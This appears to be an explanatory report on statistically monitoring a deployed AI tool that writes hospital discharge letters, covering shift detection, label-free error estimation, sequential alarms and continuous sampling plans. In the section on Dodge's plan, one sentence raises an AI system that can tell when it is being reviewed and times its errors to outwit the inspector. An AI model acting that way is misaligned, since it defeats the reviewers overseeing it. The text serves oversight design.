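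A classifier can combine many features and pick out the records least like the old ones, so that a doctor knows where to start reading. But as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out, it is poorly suited to small datasets because it can't use all of the data for the test. With 20 test records, even the best rule for the ward would reach significance only a third of the time. The hospital must also remove the dates from the records first, or the classifier will use them to separate July from January perfectly.

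### A change that leaves the inputs alone

Suppose the hospital reviews letters again in January and uses that month's records as its new reference. On 1 February, a new prescribing rule says that patients on a certain blood thinner need a kidney test every three months instead of every year. The tool goes on writing "yearly". If 30% of patients take the drug, 300 of February's thousand letters are wrong. But the mix of patients is still 60/40, so the index is

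(0.60 − 0.60) × ln(0.60/0.60) + (0.40 − 0.40) × ln(0.40/0.40) = 0

The other two tests would find nothing either. Monitoring the letters as well as the records wouldn't help, because the tool still writes what it wrote in January.

A better statistic can't solve this problem. Suppose two hospitals have the same records and the same letters, but only one has to follow the new rule. A monitor that uses only records and letters receives identical data from both, so it is equally likely to give a warning at either. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm where the letters are right, it has a 5% chance of catching the problem where three in ten are wrong, and more records won't improve those odds.

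Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Even someone who knows everything about the old cases, including the right answers, and everything about the new inputs needs further assumptions to work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases. Those assumptions must leave only one possible relationship between the new inputs and the right answers.

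This matters even when the inputs do change. For example, the tool always writes "no infection" when a record shows a fever but no test result, and the share of such records might rise from 10.8% to 14%. If a winter virus has brought in more feverish patients, and 9% of patients with such records have a hospital infection as before, about 13 letters in a thousand are wrong. If the cause is instead an outbreak in the hospital, and 36% of these patients have a hospital infection, about 50 letters in a thousand are wrong. The monitor's data are the same in both cases, so somebody has to find out why the records changed to know which error rate applies.

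The argument applies only to monitors that use nothing but inputs and outputs. A pharmacist who reads the new prescribing rule knows at once that the old letters are out of date. When someone announces a change, a hospital does better to make sure whoever runs the letter tool hears about it than to rely on detecting it in the data.

### Harmless shifts and false alarms

Many real changes in the inputs do no damage. If icy pavements bring in more patients with broken wrists, and the tool writes their letters well, the error rate falls while the stability index rises. A change matters only if the tool gets the new cases wrong, which a distance between inputs doesn't measure.

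*When to Trust a PFN* (November 2026) examines four datasets of this kind, including one on the readmission of diabetes patients. Five standard detectors distinguished the new cases from the old ones with a score of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the model's accuracy did not fall by more than 4.84 percentage points, the study's limit for harm. That limit is generous, so some of these shifts may have reduced accuracy a little, but not in proportion to how easily they were detected. Leest and colleagues write that engineers rely on such measures despite their weak correlation with losses in performance. Rahman and Tabassum respond to moderate drift only if the model's probability estimates have also become too inaccurate, which they can check only after the outcomes are known.

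With enough data, even trivial changes become statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare a customer population that was 50% male with a later sample of 100,000 that is 50.5% male. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so chance would produce a difference this large about once in 670 samples, but no bank would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. An AI company with millions of conversations a day would find significant differences almost every day, so it needs a threshold for the size of a change as well as for its significance.

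Running many tests causes false alarms even when nothing has changed. If the ward tests 20 features every day at the 5% level, it runs 600 tests in a month and should expect about 30 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used in their 2018 experiments, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 600 tests, each may give a false alarm only about 0.008% of the time, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month to at most 5%.

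The correction makes real changes harder to detect. The ward produces about 33 letters a day. In a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing one day's records with July's thousand, a gap of about 0.24 is enough to trigger a warning. After the correction, the gap must be about 0.40, so the ward would miss its winter shift of 0.35 on most days. If the ward tests once a week instead, it has more records per test and fewer tests to correct for, so a gap of about 0.15 is enough, but the warning may come up to a week later.

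### D3M: disagreement as a sign of harm

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if it makes performance excessively worse. Detecting this directly requires labels, but some methods try to estimate it without new ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), for models that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as those that predict whether a patient will die within 14 days.

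Several versions of a model can fit the old cases about equally well and still give different answers to new ones. The versions will mostly agree on a new case if the old ones left little doubt about how to answer it, so if they disagree more than usual, the model's answer is probably a guess.

1. Train the model so that its last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each case. The average determines the model's official answer, and random draws from the range provide alternative answers.
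2. Take a batch of old cases that the model wasn't trained on. Draw 5,000 sets of alternative answers, work out what share of each set differs from the official answers, and keep the largest share. Repeat this for 1,000 random batches to learn how large the maximum normally gets.
3. In use, do the same for a batch of new cases. Give a warning if the maximum is above the level that only 10% of the old batches exceeded.

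The second and third steps can be done without knowing the right answers. Suppose the maximum is nearly always below 15 disagreements in samples of 50 old cases. If the maximum for 50 new cases is 22, D3M gives a warning.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, so it doesn't cover the new prescribing rule. Even when that assumption holds, if the versions already disagree as much about the old cases as about the new ones, D3M detects a harmful shift hardly more often than it gives false alarms, however many cases it examines. This failure is less likely with a more accurate model, because fewer alternative versions fit the old cases equally well.

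Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where models are known to do worse on the new cases.

| Cases per batch | Heart disease at other hospitals | New set of everyday photographs | Cancer in tissue images from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The figures are the share of batches in which D3M gave a warning. With 50 cases, a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones detected 98% of the heart disease batches, more than D3M. But it detected only 4% of the photograph batches, where the new photographs look very much like the old ones but models make more mistakes on them. Detectron, another disagreement method, detected 83% of the photograph batches, slightly more than D3M, but it needs the original training data and has to retrain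 models during monitoring.

They also tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. A model trained on older records lost little or no accuracy on patients from 2018 to 2021, and D3M gave few false alarms, unlike the simpler detectors. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included patients over 85, accuracy fell clearly and D3M gave warnings. All the other methods also gave warnings, so D3M showed no advantage in this second test.

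These results are probably better than a hospital would get. Nguyen and colleagues chose the method's settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shifts, and a hospital can't do that for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also discarded runs that gave false alarms on more than 10% of batches of old cases, and continued until they had ten acceptable runs. A hospital could do the same, since this check needs only old cases. Even among the accepted runs, detection of the heart disease shift with 50 cases varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

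### Estimating the new error rate

D3M gives a warning but no error rate. Garg and colleagues estimate the rate from the model's confidence in its answers. Suppose the letter tool gave each letter a confidence score, and doctors reviewed all thousand of July's letters and rejected 20. The hospital sets a threshold so that 20 of the July letters score below it. If 86 of January's thousand letters score below the same threshold, the estimated error rate for January is 8.6%. Across image and text classification tasks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

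After a clean review, though, the method has no errors from which to set its threshold. If the doctor has read 59 letters and found no errors, the threshold has to go below the lowest score, and the error estimate will stay close to zero almost regardless of how later letters change. The same problem affects a 2024 method, described in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), that trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. Both methods need a review large enough to find errors.

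They also work only if confidence relates to accuracy in the same way as before. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that after a shift, confidence no longer reliably tracks accuracy, and measures of agreement can rise even while the answers are consistently wrong. The letter tool's confidence in "yearly" would be just as high in February as in January.

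Leest and colleagues use counterfactual model testing, which recreates the current conditions using old cases with known answers. If the hospital's logs show that scanning now cuts off the medicine list in 10% of records, an engineer cuts off the list in 10% of the old records too. The engineer then reweights the old cases to match the current mix of patients, using only features the fault hasn't affected. After that, the engineer runs the model again and counts the errors.

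On twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, the resulting accuracy estimates were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Estimates from reweighting alone were off by 2.6 points, and those that assumed no change were off by 3.4. The method can also show which faults are worth repairing. In the example of customers leaving a music service, a failure that removed profile data for many customers mattered little, while a changed payment code mattered more.

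But it only recreates changes that someone has identified. In the eighth week of that example, the model's performance dropped sharply as the number of customers leaving nearly doubled, but the estimate did not show the drop. The true outcomes would have arrived 37 days later.

To use this method for letters, the hospital has to keep more than the doctor's verdicts, because those don't cover a July letter that the tool redrafts from an altered record. If the doctor had also saved the correct list of medicines for each patient, a script could check the new draft against it. Someone would have to read the new draft to judge whether its account of the patient's stay is acceptable.

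### Evidence from free text

Most of these methods were first developed for models that pick an answer from a list or predict a number. For language models, *The Dice Roll Method* (September 2026) reports that commercial monitoring tools have converged on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the stability index, both of which measure change rather than harm. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (August 2026) describes a monitor for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The monitor compares structured features of requests without using their text. These features carry some information about user satisfaction, but the paper leaves linking them to answer quality for future work.

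*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of shift and performance. Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat conversations to train small models on prompts from one period, group of users or place, then tested the models on prompts from another. Their main measure of shift, MAUVE, groups prompts by their embeddings and compares how common each group is in each set. It is close to 1 when the two sets are alike. They also trained a second model on prompts like those in the test, and GPT-4o judged which of the two models gave the better answer.

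| What differed | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

As the gap in time grew, both the shift and the losses increased, so the measure gives some indication of harm. But it would be a poor guide to which shift to worry about, because prompts from different user groups were the most alike, yet the models did about as badly on them as on prompts from different places. The comparison over time isn't quite equivalent because the second model's training data also covered the earlier months, which made the two models more similar. Seegmiller and Preum also measured how well each model predicted the text of the new prompts. The results hardly differed from those for random samples, perhaps because the models had already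 been trained on so much varied text.

Confidence estimates have had some success with questions that have one right answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested its method on mathematics problems in languages other than those used to set it up. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. But the method's formal guarantee doesn't hold after such a change, and a variant that had done well on familiar data did worse than the token probabilities when the kind of mathematics changed.

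For longer texts, a program can have the model write several answers and measure how much their meaning varies. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) evaluates such a check and acknowledges that it misses errors repeated in every answer, such as when ten drafts all wrongly say "yearly".

An AI checker that reads each letter against the record comes closer to measuring what the hospital wants to know, but its results are easy to misread after a shift. The best checker in the tests by Fox and colleagues flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete ones. Suppose all the letter tool's errors are omissions. In July, when 2% of letters are bad, about 16% of flagged letters and 1.6% of unflagged letters are bad. If the hospital applies those July percentages to January's flags, it estimates an error rate of 2.2%, but January's true rate is 8.6%.

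*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that most existing estimates go wrong in this way when the true accuracy changes. The remedy is to work from how often the checker flags bad and good letters, since those rates may stay the same when the share of bad letters doesn't:

error rate = (share flagged − 0.027) / (0.246 − 0.027)

In January the checker would flag about 4.6% of the letters, which the formula converts to an estimate of 8.6%. With a thousand letters, chance variation in the number of flags could put the estimate anywhere from about 3% to 15%. The estimate is also valid only if the checker spots January's omissions as reliably as it spotted the ones used to measure it. If nobody has given it the new prescribing rule, it will pass the 300 outdated letters.

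## Tracking the error rate with a few fresh reviews

A doctor who knew the new prescribing rule would soon notice the outdated letters if she still read a few each day. Suppose she spends twenty minutes a day reading two of the ward's 33 or so daily letters, picked at random, and wants a warning when the error rate rises above 2%. The fixed-sample bound she used in July doesn't suit this purpose because it applies to a number of letters set in advance, while she wants to check the results daily and act as soon as they turn bad.

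### Testing after every letter

After each review, she could run a standard test, which calculates how likely she would be to find at least this many errors if the error rate were 2%. She would raise the alarm if that chance was 5% or less. One error in the first two letters would be enough, as would two in the first 18 or three in the first 41. Each test has at most a 5% chance of giving a false alarm, but repeating the test raises the overall chance. If the error rate stays at exactly 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% after 18 letters and 14% after 100, and it keeps rising.

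Medical researchers have faced the same problem. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often repeated tests at the 5% level would find a difference between two equally good treatments.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited testing, a false positive is certain. The ward's figures rise more slowly because errors come in whole numbers, which keeps the false positive rate of most of its tests well below 5%. Pocock proposed a stricter significance level for each test, about 1% for ten tests. But researchers have to fix the number of tests in advance, and a hospital may want to keep monitoring for as long as it uses the tool.

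The mistake is still common. According to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the usual way to monitor an AI judge is to repeat a standard test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. When nothing in the data had changed, this gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

### A score to check every day

A sequential test avoids the problem by accumulating the evidence in a single number. In the form used by Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, the doctor starts with a score of 1. After each review, she multiplies it by

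1 + 5(e − 0.02)

where e is 1 if the letter has an error and 0 if it is clean, and 0.02 is the accepted error rate. An error therefore multiplies the score by 5.9, and a clean review multiplies it by 0.9. She raises the alarm when the score reaches 20.

If the second error comes in the sixth letter, the score is 5.9² × 0.9⁴ = 22.8, and she raises the alarm. If it comes in the eighth, the score is 5.9² × 0.9⁶ = 18.5, and she carries on. A third error would then trigger the alarm if it came by the 25th letter.

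The chance that she ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, however long she continues. To see why, think of the score as the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on errors. At an error rate of exactly 2%, the average result of a bet is

0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1

so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, and at lower rates he loses. Suppose he stops as soon as he has £20. If he got there more than one time in twenty, he would end up with more than 20 × 1/20 = £1 on average, which is impossible in a game that gives him no advantage. This result is known as Ville's inequality. The real chance is below 5%, because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

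The argument mainly assumes that, whatever the earlier results were, the next letter the doctor picks has at most a 2% chance of being wrong. The letters needn't be exchangeable, and the error rate may vary as long as it stays within that limit. She must also choose the multiplier, here 5, before she knows the next result, and keep it below 50 so that the score can't become negative. If she rejects good letters, she will cause false alarms, and any errors she misses will delay a real one.

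*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls such tests anytime-valid because the statistician may stop at any time, even without planning to. In simulations for *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), one of these tests kept false positives below 5% when researchers repeated it after every ten respondents, while a conventional test went far above that.

### Harmful shifts and the running risk

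Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, applied this approach to monitoring models in use. They argued that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts and warn only when the error rate has risen by more than a preset tolerance. Their method has three steps.

1. Use the original review to calculate an upper bound on the old error rate.
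2. After each new verdict, calculate a lower bound on the new error rate, of a kind that holds at every moment at once.
3. Give a warning when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

After 59 clean letters, the ward's upper bound on the old rate is about 5%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the lower bound on the new rate must exceed 7% before the hospital gets a warning, even if the old rate was really 1%. A fixed limit, such as the 2% in the doctor's score, avoids this problem, and Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow for one.

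They tested the method on a program that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Some distortions of the images were harmless. Only moving the digit within the image consistently did harm, though to a human eye this is arguably the mildest distortion.

When the error rate drifts, their method tracks the running risk, which is the average of the error rates at every step since monitoring began. This average can stay low after a recent rise in the error rate. Suppose the letter tool has an error rate of 2% for six months and then 8.6%. A month after the rise, the running risk is 2.9%. If the hospital's limit is 4%, the running risk takes about 2.6 months to reach it, and detection takes longer still.

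Timans and colleagues' score instead tests whether the current error rate has ever gone above the limit. In their experiments, it generally gave the shortest delays among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the average of the observed errors with the limit was faster but caused too many false alarms. Using only recent results also made monitors react faster but caused more false alarms. One advantage of the running risk, however, is that it doesn't respond to a brief rise in errors that ends by itself.

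### How long the alarm takes

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay shrinks as the rise in the error rate grows. For the doctor's score, the calculation is short. At an error rate of r, the logarithm of the score changes on average by

r × ln 5.9 + (1 − r) × ln 0.9

per review. It has to climb from 0 to ln 20, or about 3. Dividing 3 by the average change gives a minimum for the average number of reviews before an alarm. The table also shows a more cautious multiplier of 1.5, with which an error multiplies the score by 2.47 and a clean review by 0.97.

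| Error rate | Multiplier 5 | Multiplier 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | may never give an alarm | 184 reviews |
| 8.6% (January's patients) | 53 reviews | 60 reviews |
| 30% (after the prescribing rule) | 7 reviews | 12 reviews |

With a multiplier of 5, the score tends to fall whenever the error rate is below about 5.6%, so the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the rate is still below 2%. Timans and colleagues recalculate the multiplier from past results, so it grows when errors have been frequent.

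At two reviews a day, the doctor would detect the effect of the prescribing rule in about four days, which no monitor of records and letters alone could do. By then about 130 letters would have gone out, 40 of them wrong. She would need at least 26 days on average to detect January's change of patients, with nearly 900 letters sent by then and about 75 of them wrong. Reading four letters a day would roughly halve both delays.

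A good record makes the score slower to react. After 59 clean reviews it has fallen to 0.002, and it would need six errors in a row to reach 20, up from two at the start. The hospital could reset the score to 1 every month, but each month would carry a new 5% risk of a false alarm, and the risk over a year could reach 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution: start a new test at every review and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. For the doctor, this amounts to resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

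With that change, a threshold of 20 guarantees only that a false alarm will take at least 20 reviews on average, or ten days. If she raises the threshold to 1,000, the average is at least 1,000 reviews, well over a year, and four errors in a row will still always trigger the alarm.

Late verdicts add to the delay. If the doctor reads each letter a week after it goes out, about 230 more will have gone out before she can count the first bad one. The false-alarm guarantee still holds with such a delay, but not if errors are reported sooner than clean results. Suppose the hospital counts an error when a family doctor phones, and counts a letter as clean after a month without a call. In the first month every verdict will be an error, so two calls will trigger the alarm however good the letters are. The hospital should enter the verdicts in the order it drew the letters, waiting for each one before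 entering the next. Pocock recommended something similar for cancer trials, where a tumour may take weeks to respond. He suggested giving every patient the same fixed period, such as three months, before counting the result.

### Correcting cheap verdicts with a few human ones

An AI checker could read all the letters in the time the doctor takes to read two, but it makes mistakes of its own. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, from February 2026, extends the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to use both kinds of verdict. It estimates the error rate as

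share the checker flags among unread letters + (share the doctor rejects − share the checker flags among the letters she read)

Suppose the checker flags 12% of a thousand letters that the doctor hasn't read. Of the hundred she has read, she rejects 8 and the checker flags 11. The checker seems to flag three percentage points too many, so the estimated error rate is 12% + (8% − 11%) = 9%. If the read and unread letters are random draws from the same pile, this correction removes the checker's bias on average, however poor the checker is. The method can also give the checker's verdicts less weight, depending on how much they helped in earlier results. It then calculates a lower bound on the running risk and compares it with the old error rate plus a tolerance, as before.

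In the experiments, each step supplied one case with a human label and 15 with only automatic verdicts. One task was to classify images as the researchers added more and more noise to them. In the other, a small language model answered questions, and from step 200 the questions were too hard for it to answer correctly.

| Task | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm with human labels only | Alarm with automatic verdicts added |
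|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

The improvement is modest. In the second task, the alarm came about 300 steps after the questions got harder, instead of 330. A better checker helps more. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model tested and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. A method that used no human labels gave no alarm in the image task. A cautious hospital should expect longer delays than these, because the researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

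A weak checker may not be worth adding. The best checker that Fox and colleagues tested missed three omissions in four. At January's error rate, a checker like that would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 8%, so 92 of the doctor's reviews with the checker would give about as precise an estimate as 100 without it. But combining the verdicts means the estimate can fall below zero or above 100%, and the method needs wider bounds to allow for this. By the paper's approximate formula for the delay, the wider bounds would outweigh the reduction in variance here, and the doctor would get her alarm sooner without the checker.

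### When the checker changes

The checker's provider may update its model too. If the hospital treats the checker's verdicts as the truth, a stricter new version will look like a decline in the letters' quality. Li distinguishes the two with anchors, which are fixed cases that people have already judged. After every five new cases, the current checker judges one anchor again. The anchors stay the same even if the letters get worse, so if the checker's verdicts on them move away from the human ones, the checker must have changed.

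Li tried this with a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher marks. With 200 anchors, the monitor identified the change in all 60 runs on an assistant's replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 cases. With 50 anchors and a quarter as many repeat judgements, it did so in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of output. Li also gave the original judge stricter instructions, which made the replies look worse than they were. The monitor correctly attributed this change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, once Li let it wait up to 300 more cases before attributing the change to the replies.

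The ward could use 200 letters that its doctors have already reviewed, so they would have no extra reading to do. But anchors go out of date when the standard changes. A checker that has learned the new prescribing rule would disagree with January's verdicts and seem to have drifted. Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically. The prediction-powered method is less vulnerable to this problem because it keeps measuring the checker's bias against the doctor's fresh verdicts. If the checker changes, the alarm may come later, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

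### Which letters to read

This works only if the doctor picks letters at random. In July the tool's overall error rate is 1.95%, within the limit. If she picks letters that look difficult, most will be for patients on many drugs, about a fifth of those will be wrong, and the score will soon reach 20 although nothing has changed. If her colleagues give her the letters they consider the best, she may never get an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a monitor could track the corrections people make, but people correct only the outputs they happen to check, which aren't a random sample.

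*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about company accounts. If an auditor chose invoices by a fixed rule, a sceptic would accept the result only once the unread invoices were too small to matter. An auditor who draws invoices at random can stop much earlier.

The doctor doesn't have to give every letter the same chance of being reviewed. In January, 40% of the letters are for patients on many drugs, and these letters contain most of the errors. Suppose she takes three quarters of her reviews from this group, still choosing at random within it. To correct for this, she uses importance weighting again, multiplying each error by its group's share of the letters divided by that group's share of the reviews.

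| Patients | Share of letters | Share of reviews | An error counts as | An error multiplies the score by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many drugs | 40% | 75% | 0.53 | 3.6 |
| Routine | 60% | 25% | 2.4 | 12.9 |

A clean review still multiplies the score by 0.9. An error in a routine letter counts for more because each routine letter she reads represents more unread ones. If the overall error rate is 2%, these weights again make the average multiplier exactly 1, so the 5% guarantee holds. With 63 reviews chosen this way, she can estimate the overall rate about as precisely as with 100 chosen evenly. But she has to update the shares whenever the mix of patients changes, or the weights will be wrong.

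An overall score can miss a decline in one small group. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but separate monitors for each topic did. The ward could keep a separate score for each group, each with its own accepted error rate, and raise the alarm when either score reaches 40. That keeps the combined chance of a false alarm at 5%. Reading more of the letters for patients on many drugs also helps, because in July an even draw of two letters a day would include only one such letter every ten days.

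The hospital can also vary the chance of review by letter, for instance by having the doctor read every letter the AI checker flags and 2% of the others. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, prove that the guarantee still holds if the monitor divides each result by that case's chance of being reviewed. They use this to certify that an error rate is low, but the same division works for an alarm. An error in a letter with a 2% chance of review then counts as 50 errors, so the hospital needs a much smaller multiplier to keep single results from dominating the score.

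Every case needs some chance of being picked, because weighting can't correct for cases that could never be picked. Anthropic's weekly review doesn't meet this requirement because it covers only the 50 or so top-ranked transcripts. If five of those places each week went to transcripts drawn at random from the rest, each would represent 10 to 20 million others. Even if a year of these reviews found no problems in the 260 random transcripts, the upper bound on the share with problems would still be about 1.2%.

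## Deciding when to review again

Monitoring can show a hospital that its letter tool may have become worse, but not how much time doctors should spend reading the letters. A doctor who reads letters that are nearly always right spends time that her patients need. If she stops too early, the errors she would have caught affect other doctors and their patients.

### The error rate at which checking pays

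Lijo measures both costs in minutes. Suppose that when a letter contains an error, the doctor needs κ minutes on average to find it. Correcting it takes R minutes, and missing it costs somebody c minutes later. In each minute of reading she has a chance of about 1/κ of finding an error that is there, which saves c − R minutes. If a share q of the letters are wrong, the first minute of reading therefore saves q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. It pays if that is more than one minute, so the break-even error rate is

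κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, correcting it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600. The break-even error rate is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

Above the break-even error rate, the best reading time is κ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the break-even rate. This is about 50 seconds for routine letters, which have an error rate of 1%, and nearly 16 minutes for letters for patients on many drugs, which have a rate of 20%. If the ward treated all of July's letters alike, it would spend about 4.2 minutes on each. If it gave each kind its own reading time, it would let through the same share of errors with an average of 1.6 minutes per letter.

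The formula depends on five assumptions:

1. A letter has at most one error that matters.
2. The chance of finding it stays the same in every minute of reading.
3. A corrected letter is right.
4. The doctor knows the error rate and minimises the total expected time, including other people's.
5. She decides in advance how long to read, and doesn't stop at the first error.

The first assumption is doubtful for a patient on eleven medicines. The second had mixed support in Lijo's test on AI reviewers, who caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The results for one and three lookups roughly match the formula's predictions, but the result for nine does not. Dropping the fifth assumption matters little, because if reviewers stop at the first error, only slightly fewer errors get through, for example 0.77% instead of 0.85% when a tenth of the drafts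 are wrong.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to meet, because the hospital is still trying to find out the error rate. Underestimating the rate also loses more time than overestimating it. At January's rate of 8.6%, a doctor who thinks the rate is a tenth of its true value loses 33.5 minutes per letter on average, including later losses, compared with 7 minutes for one who thinks it is ten times the true value.

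To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, the ward needs 352 ten-minute reviews that find no errors, or about 59 hours of reading. A tool with half that error rate would have only a 22% chance of passing all 352. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a ten-minute review catches only 86% of errors, and the ward would need about 408 reviews instead.

A patient's injury is also hard to express in minutes. If the ward counts a missed error as 6,000 lost minutes instead of 600, the break-even rate falls to 0.083%, and the ward would need about 3,600 clean reviews, which is more than three months of letters.

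In practice, a doctor will probably either read a letter properly or not read it at all. If a review takes ten minutes and catches 86% of errors, reading saves time on average when the error rate is above 10/(0.86 × 590), or about 2%. This supports the 2% limit in the ward's daily score, though the calculation depends on the accuracy of the 600-minute figure.

A run of outputs without mistakes is sometimes long enough to justify ending review. One AI model in Lijo's experiment drafted 140 financial briefs without a mistake of its own, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. At the costs in that experiment, checking was worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%, so about 67 briefs without a mistake would have been enough to justify stopping.

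### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A hospital that stopped reading after its 352nd clean letter would not notice if the tool got worse the following week. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a statistician in the Bell Telephone system, published a plan for factory production lines in which inspection never stops completely. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the plan's two steps, given here with letters in place of products.

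1. Read every letter until i letters in a row are clean.
2. Then read only a random fraction f of the letters. At the first error, go back to step 1.

The reviewer corrects every error she finds. If the error rate is p, the share of letters she reads in the long run is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The formula comes from the average length of each step. Getting i clean letters in a row takes (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) letters on average. Sampling then lasts 1/(fp) letters on average, because she reads a fraction f of the letters and a fraction p of those are wrong. The share she reads is the number of letters she reads in both steps divided by the total number of letters in both steps.

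Suppose the ward uses i = 50 and f = 0.1.

| Error rate | Letters per spell of full review | Letters per spell of sampling | Share reviewed | Errors let through, as a share of all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 1,000 | 16% | 0.84% |
| 5% | 240 | 200 | 59% | 2.05% |
| 10% | 1,930 | 100 | 96% | 0.44% |

The tool with a 5% error rate sends out a larger share of bad letters than the tool with 10%. Each spell of sampling misses nine bad letters on average, whatever the error rate, because a doctor who reads one letter in ten misses nine bad ones for each she finds. The error rate does affect how many letters those nine are spread over. At 1%, errors are so rare that sampling lasts a long time. At 10%, she hardly ever gets 50 clean letters in a row, so she reads nearly everything. At 5%, she completes a run of 50 fairly often and then soon meets another error, so a full cycle of reading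 every letter and then sampling takes only about 440 letters. The plan performs worst at an error rate of about 4.1%, when 2.2% of all letters go out wrong.

By the same reasoning, if the supplier installs a bad model while the ward is sampling, an average of nine bad letters go out before the doctor reads one, whether the new error rate is 5% or 50%. But about one time in twenty, the number is 28 or more.

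Dodge assumed a constant error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the errors without this assumption, but the limit is different. According to Hryniewicz, it is

(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i)

which for the ward is 9/60, or 15%. To reach it, the tool would have to write 50 perfect letters while the doctor reads everything, and then get every letter wrong until she finds one. Critics of this figure have compared such a process to an evil demon trying to outwit the inspector, and few factories have one. It is less far-fetched for an AI system that can tell when someone is reviewing it.

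Another plan gives a much better guarantee against the demon. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes a family of plans that Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1945. Suppose the doctor reads one letter from each successive ten in the month's thousand, and at the second error reads everything that remains. For each error she finds, there are on average nine more in the letters she skipped, so on average at most 18 of the thousand letters go out wrong, or 1.8%, however the error rate changes during the month. Girshick warns that the demon can still bunch the errors, so that the average hides some very bad stretches. For a hospital, 18 wrong letters on one day could be worse than 18 over a month, particularly if they all have the same fault.

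Both plans rely on the doctor finding every error in what she reads. If the tool's error rate is 10% and she catches only half the bad letters, the rate looks like 5% to her. She therefore reads 59% of the letters instead of 96%, and misses half the errors in those. About 7% of all letters then go out with errors, compared with 0.44% if she missed nothing.

Dodge's plan is also awkward to run, because a single error sends the ward back to full review. A 1951 variant by Dodge and Mary Torrey continues sampling after a first error and returns to full review only if another error turns up within the next k letters read. With k = 50, the ward would change its routine less often, but at a 5% error rate, 2.9% of letters would go out with errors instead of 2.05%.

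### The first part off the line

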